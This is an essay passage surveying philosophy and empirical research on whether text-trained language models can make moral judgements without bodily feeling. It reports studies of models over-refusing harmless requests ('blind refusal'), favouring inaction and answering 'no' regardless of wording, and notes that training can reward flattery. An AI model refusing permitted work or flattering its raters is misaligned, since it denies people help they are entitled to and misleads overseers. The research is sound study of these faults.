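The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends the second claim. *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (Eggers, 2022) reports that Prinz and Hanno Sauer think the psychological evidence shows that moral judgements are made of emotions. The evidence is a weak basis for that. Experiments with disgust, ginger and brain-injured patients examine what changes people's judgements, and even a strong effect would leave open whether emotions are part of a judgement or only influence it.

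Prinz's view doesn't require people to be upset whenever they judge, which makes it more plausible than it first sounds. A tax lawyer can calmly judge that fraud is wrong, provided she is disposed to feel angry when others commit it and guilty if she does. She doesn't have to share the victims' suffering either. Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, argues that empathy is neither part of moral judgement nor necessary to cause it, and that its biases can make it harmful. Anger, disgust and guilt matter more. Since Prinz also regards emotions as perceptions of changes in the body, he gives the body a definite role in moral judgement, which not every sentimentalist does.

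A sentimentalist can say that the second brother is only reporting that the plan belongs with the things other people condemn, as an atheist might say which foods a religion forbids, and isn't judging it to be wrong. This would explain why his remark sounds hollow. But his disagreement with the first brother seems to be about the same question as the sister's. The comparison with the atheist also fits badly with the second brother's ability to correct his sister, since he is working out for himself what is wrong with the plan.

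### Judgement as responding to reasons

Rationalists think the second brother's moral judgement is complete. They hold that judging an act wrong means recognising and weighing the considerations against it. Kantians hold that morality binds every rational being, whatever it wants or feels. In *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, Kauppinen (2022) contrasts Hume with philosophers such as Kant, who treat emotions as distortions of moral thought or as consequences of judgements reached without them. Some rationalists add that a fully rational person who judged an act wrong would act on that judgement. They would call the second brother irrational for signing the papers, but would still say he knows the plan is wrong.

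Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, applies this view to machines. Suppose engineers and philosophers try to build a robot that acts for moral reasons and can be responsible for what it does. They can give it anything except phenomenal consciousness, so there is nothing it feels like to be the robot. Semler argues that they could still succeed, but doesn't claim that any present system is a moral agent.

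The robot would need moral concepts. Pain seems the hardest one, but Semler points out that an agent can grasp much of the concept without feeling pain. People in pain want it to stop, it changes how they behave, and causing it is bad. An agent that knows these things can work out its obligations. The robot would also have to respond to reasons. If the short way home would injure a bystander and the long way would hurt nobody, it must foresee the injury, count it against the short way and change its route.

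The robot would also need to understand why acts are wrong. Semler borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion when the case changes. None of this seems to require feeling. Even motivation may not require it, because many philosophers define a desire by its effects. On that definition, the robot wants strangers to be well if it has a state that, together with its beliefs, leads it to help them.

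The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks that a robot like this would miss part of the concept of wrongness. He compares it to a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of everything she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about red that other people draw, but she couldn't grasp how it affects their moods, because that depends on how it looks. Semler replies that the woman plainly has the concept of red, and that she can learn from other people what colours do to them. She might still make mistakes, as the blind adults did who had trouble sorting animals by colour, but a person who is sometimes wrong about colours still has beliefs about them.

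A more modest objection is that a judge needs some experience of pain or pleasure, though not of every kind. Semler answers that people's own feelings contribute little to their moral understanding. Someone who has known only ordinary sadness can't infer what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent the attempt. Nobody knows how an octopus's suffering feels, yet many people understand why it is wrong to cause it. These examples show that a judge needn't share the victim's experience, but every judge in them has suffered in some way. A being that had never minded anything might learn that octopuses avoid injury without seeing why anyone should care. Semler mainly tries to shift the burden of proof, and admits that the claim is partly speculative because nothing yet has moral understanding without consciousness.

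### Judgement as perception

Both accounts tend to start from a case that somebody has already described. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch was more interested in what happens earlier, when a person sees or fails to see what is in front of them. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (Janna van Grunsven, 2026) builds on Murdoch's work. A father who feels his child shivering wraps her up without having to reason that she is cold. People learn to do this by living among others, who teach them what deserves notice and how to respond. The psychologist James Gibson called this the education of attention. It can continue throughout life, as when the parent of an autistic child gradually learns to read movements that other people dismiss as meaningless.

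Van Grunsven argues that such perception requires a living body. She draws on enactivism, a theory that minds belong to organisms that have to keep themselves alive. A hungry animal sees an apple as something to eat because it needs food, and she argues that without needs or concerns of some kind, nothing would stand out as important. This is the most direct argument for a bodily requirement, because it makes the body the source of the concern that makes some facts stand out. It also has implications that many people would reject. If only living things can make sense of the world, then a computer can't make sense of a contract or a chess position any more than it can make sense of a moral question.

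Living among others can also teach people to misperceive them. Van Grunsven reports that in the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect, employers won 92 per cent of court cases. She treats this as a failure to see disabled people properly, although the wording of the law or the weakness of some cases could also explain the figure. She still doesn't want software to replace human judges, who meet defendants in person. Judges' values also change as they grow older and as new judges take over, whereas a program that learns from past rulings may keep repeating them.

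The second brother's indifference might harm his judgement indirectly, by making him less attentive. He is right about the plan partly because his brother and sister have laid it out for him. On a visit to the hospital, he might not notice how often their mother talks about driving home. But people who don't care about others can still pay close attention to them. A confidence trickster, for example, may study his victims more carefully than their friends do.

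### What the critics say a machine lacks

Critics who doubt that AI can be moral make different claims, which between them draw on all three accounts. *Moral zombies*, by the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021), stays closest to Hume. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experience. Véliz argues that a zombie couldn't be a moral agent, because "entities that do not feel cannot value". If a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and it stops, it is doubtful that her pain was its reason, since it has never felt any. Algorithms are in a similar position. A robot that carries a struggling woman's shopping is following an instruction, and what people call its values are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers attached.

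Writing before ChatGPT appeared, Véliz says that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. This contrast is now dated, because people often change a language model's answers by arguing with it. Véliz could reply that the argument is just another input that alters the output. But an argument also works on a person by changing the state of their brain, so she has to rely on the claim about feeling to distinguish the two cases.

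Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, defends only the claim that models don't feel. In an article that Mint published in 2026, he argues that feelings arise from the chemistry of living bodies, and points out that an opioid changes a person's pain by binding to receptors. This is good evidence that human pain depends on chemistry, but it doesn't rule out other ways of producing pain. Suleyman also says that simulating something is different from producing it, because a computer model of a hurricane doesn't blow the roofs off houses. He is writing about whether models are conscious and deserve moral concern. The hurricane comparison is less useful for deciding whether they can make moral judgements, since a program that simulates a chess player really does play chess. Rationalists would expect moral judgement to be like chess in this respect.

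Anthropic has said that it wants Claude to be good, wise and virtuous, and it has sought help from Catholic clergy and other Christians. In *Anthropic Wants Claude to Be Moral. Is Religion Really the Answer?* (2026), an essay in The New York Times, the psychologist David DeSteno argues that this use of religion will probably fail because Claude has no body. He assumes that Claude has already absorbed the scriptures and sermons, but it can't fast, prostrate itself or sing in a congregation. Research on religion links good health and happiness much more strongly to practising a faith than to merely identifying with one.

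Health and happiness are different from virtue, though, and the finding may not apply to a model. A person can read many sermons without changing much, but training on text changes a model's dispositions directly, for better or worse. DeSteno gives a good reason to think that Claude can't become virtuous in one of the ways that people do, but he would need a further argument to rule out the others.

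In *What AI Can't Know*, published in the magazine Lion's Roar, the psychologist M. J. Crockett makes a related case from Buddhism that ethical wisdom is embodied and relational, and that people cultivate it together. Crockett describes lying in the grass with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax a few days before Halifax had heart surgery, and remarks that nobody can do that with a chatbot. Crockett also recalls learning from Buddhism that people cannot reach perfect right answers, and wonders whether the idea of a Buddhist AI might itself be a delusion.

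Wisdom in this sense includes knowing how to keep a frightened friend company as well as what to say about a moral problem. The biologist Francisco Varela was interested in something similar, which he called ethical know-how. Gallagher (2024), in *An Adventure in Ethics*, explains that Varela based the idea on his enactive principles and was influenced by Hubert Dreyfus's work on expertise. The second brother has little such know-how, but he could still be right about the car.

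### Learning morality as a concept

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, come close to the opposite view. They treat a concept as a web of connections. A child learns what fairness is by connecting the word with norms of behaviour, with effort and with reward, until "That's unfair!" calls up all of these. Training gives a language model the same kind of web, drawn from far more people than a child will ever meet. Pock and colleagues think that values such as fairness are what a whole society has made of them over time, and that text records this very well. For learning such things, they write, "disembodiment will do". A body may even get in the way, because it ties a person to a particular point of view.

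They conclude that a model trained only to predict text already contains many moral outlooks, and that later training removes most of them in favour of the developer's own. In their hypothetical example, a model's answer is that helping a friend to spread fake news is not wrong. They suggest that, before correcting the model, people might treat this answer as evidence of an outlook that exists in society.

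This is a good argument that models have moral knowledge, but a weaker one that they judge. A model can contain everybody's verdicts on spreading fake news without having reached its own. Pock and colleagues themselves say that models have no intentions, fail to give one context priority over another, and convey meaning much as a society does. But judging the siblings' plan means taking a side. If so, the later training that Pock and colleagues regard as a loss may bring a model closer to judging, because it leaves the model with fairly steady tendencies to condemn some things and accept others. They also acknowledge that text leaves out cultures with strong oral traditions. Text also leaves out much of the silent avoidance that Yancy and Rump describe, so a model may make a society's values look better than they are.

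### Testing the argument

Much of the case against models depends on a short argument:

1. Moral judgement requires feeling.
2. Language models don't feel.
3. Therefore, language models don't make moral judgements.

The conclusion follows only if "feeling" means the same in both premises. If it means a conscious emotion at the time of judging, the first premise is false, unless the tax lawyer makes no moral judgements at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a sentiment much more broadly, to include desires, plans and dispositions. On that definition, the first premise is plausible but the second is doubtful, because a trained model is disposed to condemn some things and refuse some requests. Prinz can avoid the difficulty by saying that judgement requires a disposition to have conscious emotions. This version is consistent and excludes models if Suleyman is right about biology.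 But Prinz then has to explain why the emotions must be conscious, when a disposition without consciousness could produce the same words and conduct.

Véliz accepts both premises, although her conclusion is about moral agency, which includes being accountable for one's actions. Semler rejects the first and doesn't need to dispute the second. Pock and colleagues also reject the first, at least for grasping moral concepts. Suleyman defends the second and takes no position on the first. He criticises Anthropic for leaving the second open by treating Claude's moral status as a serious question in its guidelines for the model. Van Grunsven would replace "feeling" in the first premise with the concerns of a living creature. DeSteno and Crockett don't rely on either premise, because something might be able to judge and still have no way of becoming good.

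If the second brother is possible, he is a counterexample to the first premise. The closest real cases are probably psychopaths, and both sides cite them in support. Véliz says that they can report what other people think is right and wrong but have no moral convictions of their own. She also cites evidence that the most callous psychopaths tend to tolerate the most pain, which suggests that a dulled sense of one's own pain might contribute to indifference to other people's. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality and just be bad moral agents. The dispute is hard to settle because psychopaths have some feelings and also have trouble controlling their behaviour. Studying someone who lacked only moral feeling would be more informative.

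Suppose a chatbot says that the plan is wrong and refuses to write the message about the garage. Unlike the second brother, who has the same verdict but no motive to act on it, the chatbot has something that at least behaves like a motive. Hume argued that moral judgements move people to act, and by that standard the chatbot does better than the brother. Véliz would say that it refuses only because its developers trained it to. But anyone who thinks that the brother judges and the chatbot doesn't must be relying on some difference other than motivation. That difference might be that he had moral feelings as a child, when he learned what "wrong" means, or that his mother can hold him to account.

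### Would an imitation reach different verdicts?

Even if the argument succeeds and a model only imitates moral judgement, we can't infer from this what verdicts it will give. A zombie, by definition, says and does whatever a person would, so it would condemn the siblings' plan and give the sister's reasons.

The difference could still matter for other reasons. Véliz worries most that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, they will let the developers off too lightly. She argues that punishing a robot would be only for show, because it has nothing to lose. If a chatbot had invented the story about the garage, the mother could sensibly blame her children for using it and perhaps the company for selling it. This would hold even if the chatbot's moral verdicts were normally excellent.

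A critic who predicts that the verdicts will differ needs a further claim about how real machines fall short of the imaginary zombie. Véliz's claim is that a machine that follows rules will be following a substitute for morality, because she doubts that anyone can write morality down as a set of rules. A programmer who wants a machine not to cause suffering might tell it never to make people cry, but then the machine will refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the next unfamiliar case will need another. Semler answers that this is a problem with rulebooks and has nothing to do with consciousness.

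Language models don't work from a rulebook of that kind, and they would handle the vaccination example correctly. But part of Véliz's worry still applies, because a model in training can get high ratings through flattery as well as good judgement. Children can similarly learn to please their parents instead of learning to be kind. A sentimentalist might say that a child has some protection, because she feels sorry for the friend she has hurt even when her parents praise her. If a model has no equivalent protection, its verdicts should be least reliable where the raters would approve of the wrong answer.

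## Where do language models' moral judgements differ from people's, and is the missing body the reason?

Language models agree with people about most everyday moral questions, including some that people seem to answer partly through feeling. Researchers have also measured clear differences. Models prefer inaction more strongly than people do, change their verdicts when the wording changes, and misjudge what people outside the West value. The missing body might cause any of these differences, but so far they are better explained by the text that models learn from, the later training that turns them into assistants, or the way researchers ask the questions.

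Researchers can test the bodily explanation. People who take ginger judge some moderately disgusting acts more mildly, and people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) are more willing than others to endorse harming one person to save several. If models make moral errors because they lack the bodily signals that ginger and vmPFC damage reduce, they should also judge such acts too mildly and endorse such harm too readily.

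### What text conveys about right and wrong

BERT, a text-only model from 2018, provided an early sign of agreement. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) took its embeddings of questions such as "Should I lie?" and found the direction along which they varied most, which ran roughly from "do" to "don't". They could then score any new phrase from −1 to 1 by its position along that direction. "Killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4, so the score depended on more than the verb. The scores correlated with the yes-or-no answers of two groups of people, at 0.78 and 0.79.

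The model oddly gave "helping old people" a score of only 0.1, though nearly everyone approved of it. It gave "eating meat" −0.6, but the two groups of people disagreed about eating meat. The 29 students in one group split evenly, while the 234 people the researchers recruited online were strongly in favour, so no model could have matched both groups. The method also depended on choosing verbs that were clearly good, bad or neutral. When the researchers picked verbs at random, the correlation was moderate at best.

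Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for finer distinctions in 14 newer models. They used moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop. It divides morality into distinct concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sanctity, which many researchers call purity, is the concern most closely connected with disgust.

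For each concern, the team gave a model short stories about violations and recorded its internal activity at the end of each one. They averaged the activity over those stories and subtracted the average for a set of contrasting stories:

$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\mathbf{h}_i-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}\mathbf{h}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the activity after story $i$, $A$ is the set of stories about, for example, sanctity, and $B$ is the contrasting set. The result, $\mathbf{v}$, is a direction in the model's internal activity. After scaling $\mathbf{v}$ to a length of 1, the team could score a new text by calculating $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, which measures how far the text's activity $\mathbf{h}$ lies along that direction. They tried this on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing the models the labels.

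Seven of the models had only been pretrained. In all seven, the scores separated posts about each of the five concerns from the comparison posts, most clearly for sanctity in a small Qwen model. A system trained only to predict text can therefore distinguish what people find defiling from other kinds of wrong. However, the separation was often slight. The team reports only that a labelled post outscored a comparison post more than 55 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Posts about sanctity probably also mention sex, food and religion more often, so some of the separation may reflect their topic rather than their moral content.

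Yu and colleagues also added these directions to the models' activity while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. The directions therefore influence the models' moral answers, though this doesn't show that they work like unease or disgust.

Models also reproduce the best-known effect of feeling on people's moral judgements. *A moral Turing test* reports that two models from the GPT-3.5 generation, given scenarios from Greene's research, accepted a sacrifice more readily when the harm was impersonal, as people do. On this test, models with no body were more like healthy people than like the vmPFC patients. This is only weak evidence against the bodily explanation, because the trolley problem is among the most discussed examples in philosophy and a model could have learned the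 usual answers from those discussions.

### Advice that people prefer to an ethicist's

People often prefer models' moral advice to other people's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

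Appiah is only one ethicist, and he writes to interest newspaper readers as well as to advise them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such results with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are. Good prose may also have helped the model. In an earlier experiment, 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of undergraduates. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply, attributes the model's advantage to its writing style.

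The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*, has tested models more directly. His *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) defines moral competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on moral reasons. He thinks leading models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

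Part of Lazar's evidence comes from 1,000 written cases that cover the different moral foundations in settings from family life to politics. His team asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case. When the team surrounded the cases with irrelevant detail or an unrelated chat, the models still picked out much the same features. A very small model failed badly under the same conditions, so the test could detect at least a gross lack of sensitivity. Lazar concedes that it may still be too easy to reveal subtler faults. His lab's first experiment, in 2025, had only 12 cases, but in it irrelevant detail did lower models' performance relative to people's.

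Lazar is assessing research from his own lab, which has had some funding from OpenAI, but he openly acknowledges that most of it measures whether models can identify the right considerations, and much less measures whether they act on them. He also says that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already picked out most of what matters.

For this reason, Lazar's team has begun testing models on video filmed from a person's point of view. They labelled 190 clips with the morally relevant facts and the reasons those facts provide. Lazar says the team can't yet make definite claims about how well models reason from what they see. The project has no human baseline, so it can't show whether models' moral reasoning suffers more than people's when a scene isn't described in words. A clearer test would give models and people the same scenes as both written summaries and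 unedited video.

### The advice to do nothing

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with those of 285 people from a representative American sample on 22 problems. In the 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work or allow a medically assisted suicide, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The other nine problems set a person's own interests against the common good, such as when people must save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people in these.

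In dilemmas where acting breaks a rule, the models favoured acting less than people did. If they lacked the aversion that stops people from harming one person to save several, they should have favoured it more, as people with vmPFC damage do.

The models also tended to answer "no", however the researchers phrased the question. If the younger sister asked a chatbot, "Should I tell my mother about the plan?", it might say no. If she instead asked, "Should I keep the plan from my mother?", it might also say no, which is the opposite advice. Cheung and colleagues tested for this by rewriting dilemmas in logically equivalent forms and giving them to another 474 people. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that people's answers stayed fairly stable while the models' did not. The same biases appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum,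 so they aren't limited to philosophers' puzzles.

The researchers then looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: one with pretraining only, one trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases towards inaction and "no". None of the three has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why the chatbot version differed from the others. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model to behave as its company and users thought a good chatbot should. This is plausible, since raters are unlikely to mark an answer down for being cautious. It also fits the sentimentalist's worry that a model trained on approval will make mistakes where people approve of the wrong answer.

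This is only one family of models, however, and other biases may begin earlier. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning (the further training that follows) and chance on a range of cognitive biases. They attribute the biases more to pretraining than to fine-tuning. But tracing a bias to either stage gives no particular reason to think the missing body caused it.

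Lazar describes a related fault that he calls blind refusal. His team wrote cases in which a user asks for help getting round a rule that is unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and helping would hurt nobody. They also wrote cases in which a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same rate in both kinds of case. xAI's Grok was willing to help with the harmless requests but also with many of the harmful ones. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two better, though not perfectly.

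Some models are much more prone than others to enforce absurd rules. People often feel indignant when they meet such a rule, but the lack of that bodily reaction can't explain why the models differ, because Claude, Gemini and GPT all lack bodies. Lazar thinks the difference comes from the companies' training methods.

Fine-tuning might also hide an effect of the missing body. A chatbot trained never to approve of killing will reject pushing the man off the footbridge even if nothing in it resembles horror at the thought. The absence of the vmPFC pattern in chatbots is therefore weak evidence that the missing body makes no difference. Researchers would do better to look for the pattern in models that have only been pretrained, because those models haven't yet been trained to give answers people approve of.

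### Exaggerated ratings and changeable answers

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard's team asked two OpenAI models to predict how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

This is possible because a correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If people rate four acts 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale and a model rates them 1, 4, 7 and 10, the correlation is perfect, although the ratings match only once. The real models similarly tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. If weaker feeling makes people more lenient, as it does in the ginger studies, lacking a body should have made the models rate bad acts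 less harshly than people did.

The models also used only a small part of the rating scale, which may be partly an effect of the test itself. Lazar points out that models give certain numbers more often because those numbers are common in their training data. A model that repeats the same few numbers will differ from people on any questionnaire, even one unrelated to morality.

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found another kind of exaggeration when he asked four models whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. Like people, the models generally preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences were more uncompromising than people's. Some of this difference may come from comparing many people with a single model. If 60 people in 100 would save the younger of two pedestrians, the group's preference looks moderate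 because its members disagree. A model with an equally slight preference may choose the younger one almost every time, which makes its preference look extreme.

Models' moral judgements can also depend on trivial features of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences can't be upheld, because the way researchers presented the options had distorted the results. The lack of a bodily signal doesn't directly explain this sensitivity to labels. It could contribute indirectly, if a strong feeling about the case would have outweighed the label's effect, but better training might give a model equally firm preferences.

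In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to judge published dilemmas, saying, "As an AI, I do not have personal feelings." The researchers then told them to choose one of the options. A model's verdict under this instruction may differ from the advice it would give a worried user, with whom it would probably discuss both sides.

These experiments mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, and some of the faults may have shrunk since then. Lazar says that models have sometimes answered even identical questions inconsistently, but he expects that combining several sampled answers will soon produce fairly coherent judgements.

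### Do models underrate purity?

If bodily signals affect any moral judgements, they should affect those about purity, where ginger made people more lenient. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Aliah Zewail, Mohammad Atari and colleagues asked models to predict how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the researchers compared these predictions with the answers of 90,802 people. The models underestimated how much people in most countries care about purity and equality, and tended to overestimate how much Westerners care about compassion and authority.

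Equality has no obvious connection with nausea, so the models' inability to feel nausea would explain only half of that result. It also wouldn't explain why the predictions were worst for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Nigerians and Canadians have the same kinds of bodily signals, but Canadians and people like them have written far more of the text that models learn from. The underestimates for non-Western countries persisted when the researchers asked the questions in local languages. Atari suspects that the causes include both the training data and the later stage in which human reviewers, often Westerners, teach the models to be polite.

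Zewail and colleagues measured how well models know other people's values, not how the models themselves judge. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating his dead dog might still know how many of his neighbours would be appalled, and a strict moralist might get the number wrong. The errors the study found could lead models to give bad advice, but they don't show that the models judge impure acts too mildly.

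Researchers who asked models for their own answers have sometimes found the opposite. *AI Psychometrics* gave several earlier models a standard questionnaire and found that they emphasised purity, authority and loyalty more than politically moderate Americans did. The form of the questions may also affect the results. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) explains that the standard questionnaire asks how relevant a concern is to judging right and wrong, whereas a later test asks people to rate how serious particular violations are. A model could rate purity as highly relevant and still rate a given act of defilement as a minor violation.

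An older experiment compared information about feelings with patterns in text more directly. Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020), in *Contextualized moral inference*, trained simple programs to predict which moral concern people would say a short story violated. On a set of 132 stories, a program that used sentence embeddings was right 66 per cent of the time, while one that used ratings of how pleasant, exciting and powerful people find each word was right only 23 per cent of the time. The second program averaged the ratings over all the words in a story, so it had only three numbers to work with for each story. The result shows that the emotional tone of a story's words is a poor guide to the kind of wrong it describes, but the experiment did not test what a reader's own reaction to the whole story might add.

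The better program also made mistakes about purity. It classed a man taking drugs on a bus as a violation of care, while people had classed it as a violation of purity. But drugs do harm people, and the program made similar mistakes about loyalty and fairness.

Fine-tuning can also change how models represent purity. Yu and colleagues found that it made posts about sanctity easier to distinguish in Mistral-7B but made all five concerns harder to distinguish in a small Qwen model. So if a chatbot underrates purity, its developer's choices could be the cause, rather than the training text or the missing body. It remains uncertain whether models underrate purity at all, because none of these studies compares how models and people judge disgusting acts with how they judge equally serious acts of harm.

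### What would a decisive comparison need?

To show that the missing body changes models' verdicts, researchers would first need cases in which a bodily reaction demonstrably changes people's verdicts. The moderately disgusting acts from the ginger studies and the dilemmas that divided opinion in the vmPFC research are good candidates. Each would need a matched case in which weakening the bodily reaction doesn't change people's verdicts. For example, researchers could pair a story about a man who serves his guests soup from an unused bedpan with one about a man who quietly leaves his friends to pay his share of a bill. The stories should be the same length, and people should think the two acts about equally wrong and disagree about them to the same extent. Both stories should be new, so that no model has been trained on people's opinions of them.

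The researchers would also need models that differ only in their training signal. They could start with copies of the same pretrained model and give them all the same further text. Some copies would also learn from records of people's bodily reactions to thousands of situations, such as changes in heart rate or signs of nausea. Others would get the same records with each reaction matched to the wrong situation. Without this second group, the researchers couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the content of the records or from the extra training. Each group would need several copies because training involves chance. The researchers should also test the models before they are trained to be assistants, since that training might hide the effect.

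The result they would be looking for is an improvement that is larger on the bodily cases than on the matched ones. If $G$ is the average gap between a model's ratings and people's, they could calculate

$$E=(G_{\text{text}}-G_{\text{signal}})_{\text{bodily cases}}-(G_{\text{text}}-G_{\text{signal}})_{\text{matched cases}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the extra signal reduces the gap from 2.0 points to 1.2 on the bodily cases and from 1.0 to 0.9 on the matched ones. Then $E$ is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. If the bodily explanation is right, $E$ should be clearly above zero with the real records and close to zero with the shuffled ones. If the gap shrank equally on both kinds of case, the records would have helped the model with moral judgement in general, but without the larger benefit on bodily cases expected under the bodily explanation.

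The text-only copies should also err by being too lenient. Their ratings of the soup story should be closer to those of people who have taken ginger than to those of people who have taken a placebo. If the copies were too severe, something other than the missing body would be causing the error.

None of the experiments described here makes this comparison, though several include parts of it. Cheung and colleagues kept pretraining constant and varied the later training, but none of their versions of Llama learned from a bodily signal, and they didn't sort their dilemmas by whether a bodily reaction affects people's answers. Itzhak and colleagues offer a way to separate the effects of training from chance. Yang and colleagues compared text models with versions given vision, but they tested sensory knowledge, not moral judgements.

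Even if training on records of people's nausea clearly succeeded, the model might only have learned to predict human verdicts better, because those records are data about other people's bodies. That improvement would still show that text had left out something that matters to those verdicts.

A clear failure would also be informative, provided the records were good. Heart rate rises with fear, excitement and climbing stairs, so it might be too crude a measurement for a model to learn anything from. The researchers would need to show that the records could predict people's verdicts on the bodily cases before concluding that they couldn't help the model.

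### Why agreement may not extend to new situations

A high average score can hide serious failures in rare cases. Suppose 95 of the 100 cases in a test are familiar, and a model agrees with people on 98 per cent of those but only 40 per cent of the five unfamiliar ones. Its overall score will be about 95 per cent. Most tests draw on published dilemmas, advice columns and internet forums, so they consist mostly of the kinds of situation people have already written about.

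Lazar worries about this because machine-learning systems in general do badly on cases unlike those in their training. His team looked for a warning sign by testing whether models' preferences are coherent. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, with each version better than the last. For example, a charity feeds ten people, then 50, then 200. A model then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should choose the charity more often as the number of people fed rises.

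On this test, one model with only pretraining scored 10 per cent, and the best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent. The models could usually identify the better version, putting the seven versions in the right order about 97 per cent of the time, but they still failed to choose consistently. Some failures may be due to chance, because 20 choices give only a rough estimate of how often a model prefers something.

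The models were more coherent on subjects that their training as assistants had probably covered. Lazar suggests that this training brings out one fairly consistent character from the many that a pretrained model can imitate, and that this character may weaken on unfamiliar subjects. He hasn't yet tested this. If he is right, more varied training might make the models more coherent on those subjects without any bodily signal.

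A person can feel that something is wrong before anyone has described it, as the younger sister did. The worry is that a model, lacking a body, might get no such warning.

That is a reasonable conjecture, but if Greene is right about how intuitions become reliable, people's own feelings may also be poor guides to a new kind of wrong, because nobody has much experience of it. A test would need moral situations that depend on, say, an invented technology or an unfamiliar institution. It would have to compare models with people whose feelings are intact and with people whose feelings the researchers have weakened. It would also have to measure how much people agree about such cases, because if they hardly agree, a model's failure to match the average verdict wouldn't show that it had judged badly.

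## What do text-trained models inherit of bodily prejudice, and what do they miss?

A gut feeling can warn a person about a wrong that nobody has described, but it can also make her avoid someone who has done nothing wrong. If prejudice works partly through the body, as it did in Yancy's elevator, a judge without a body might be fairer. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that the evidence is firmly against the hope that AI will rid decisions of bias. On the opposite view, a judge without a body is less fair, because a model learns the results of people's prejudice from their writing but lacks the discomfort that might have made it stop and check.

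Text-trained models inherit a good deal of prejudice, and it affects some of their choices. It is less clear that they need to feel discomfort to counter it. Some recent models become much less biased when they reason before answering and others don't, and a body can't explain the difference because none of them has one.

### Prejudice in the statistics of words

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test for word embeddings by measuring similarity between words instead of reaction time. They took a name's average similarity to a list of pleasant words, subtracted its average similarity to a list of unpleasant words, and compared the results for different groups of names. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), embeddings made from large collections of text, such as Wikipedia and Google News, consistently reproduced the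 biases that the original test finds in people. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) quotes the team's conclusion that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

Embeddings only reflect which words occur together, so a model can associate a group with unpleasantness without finding anything unpleasant. Some psychologists think people acquire implicit biases in a similar way, by automatically picking up on what tends to occur together around them, whatever they believe about it (described in Apsel and Jones, 2026, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*). If they are right, the body may matter less to how people learn a stereotype than to how they react when they meet someone who seems to fit it.

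### Fair answers and biased choices

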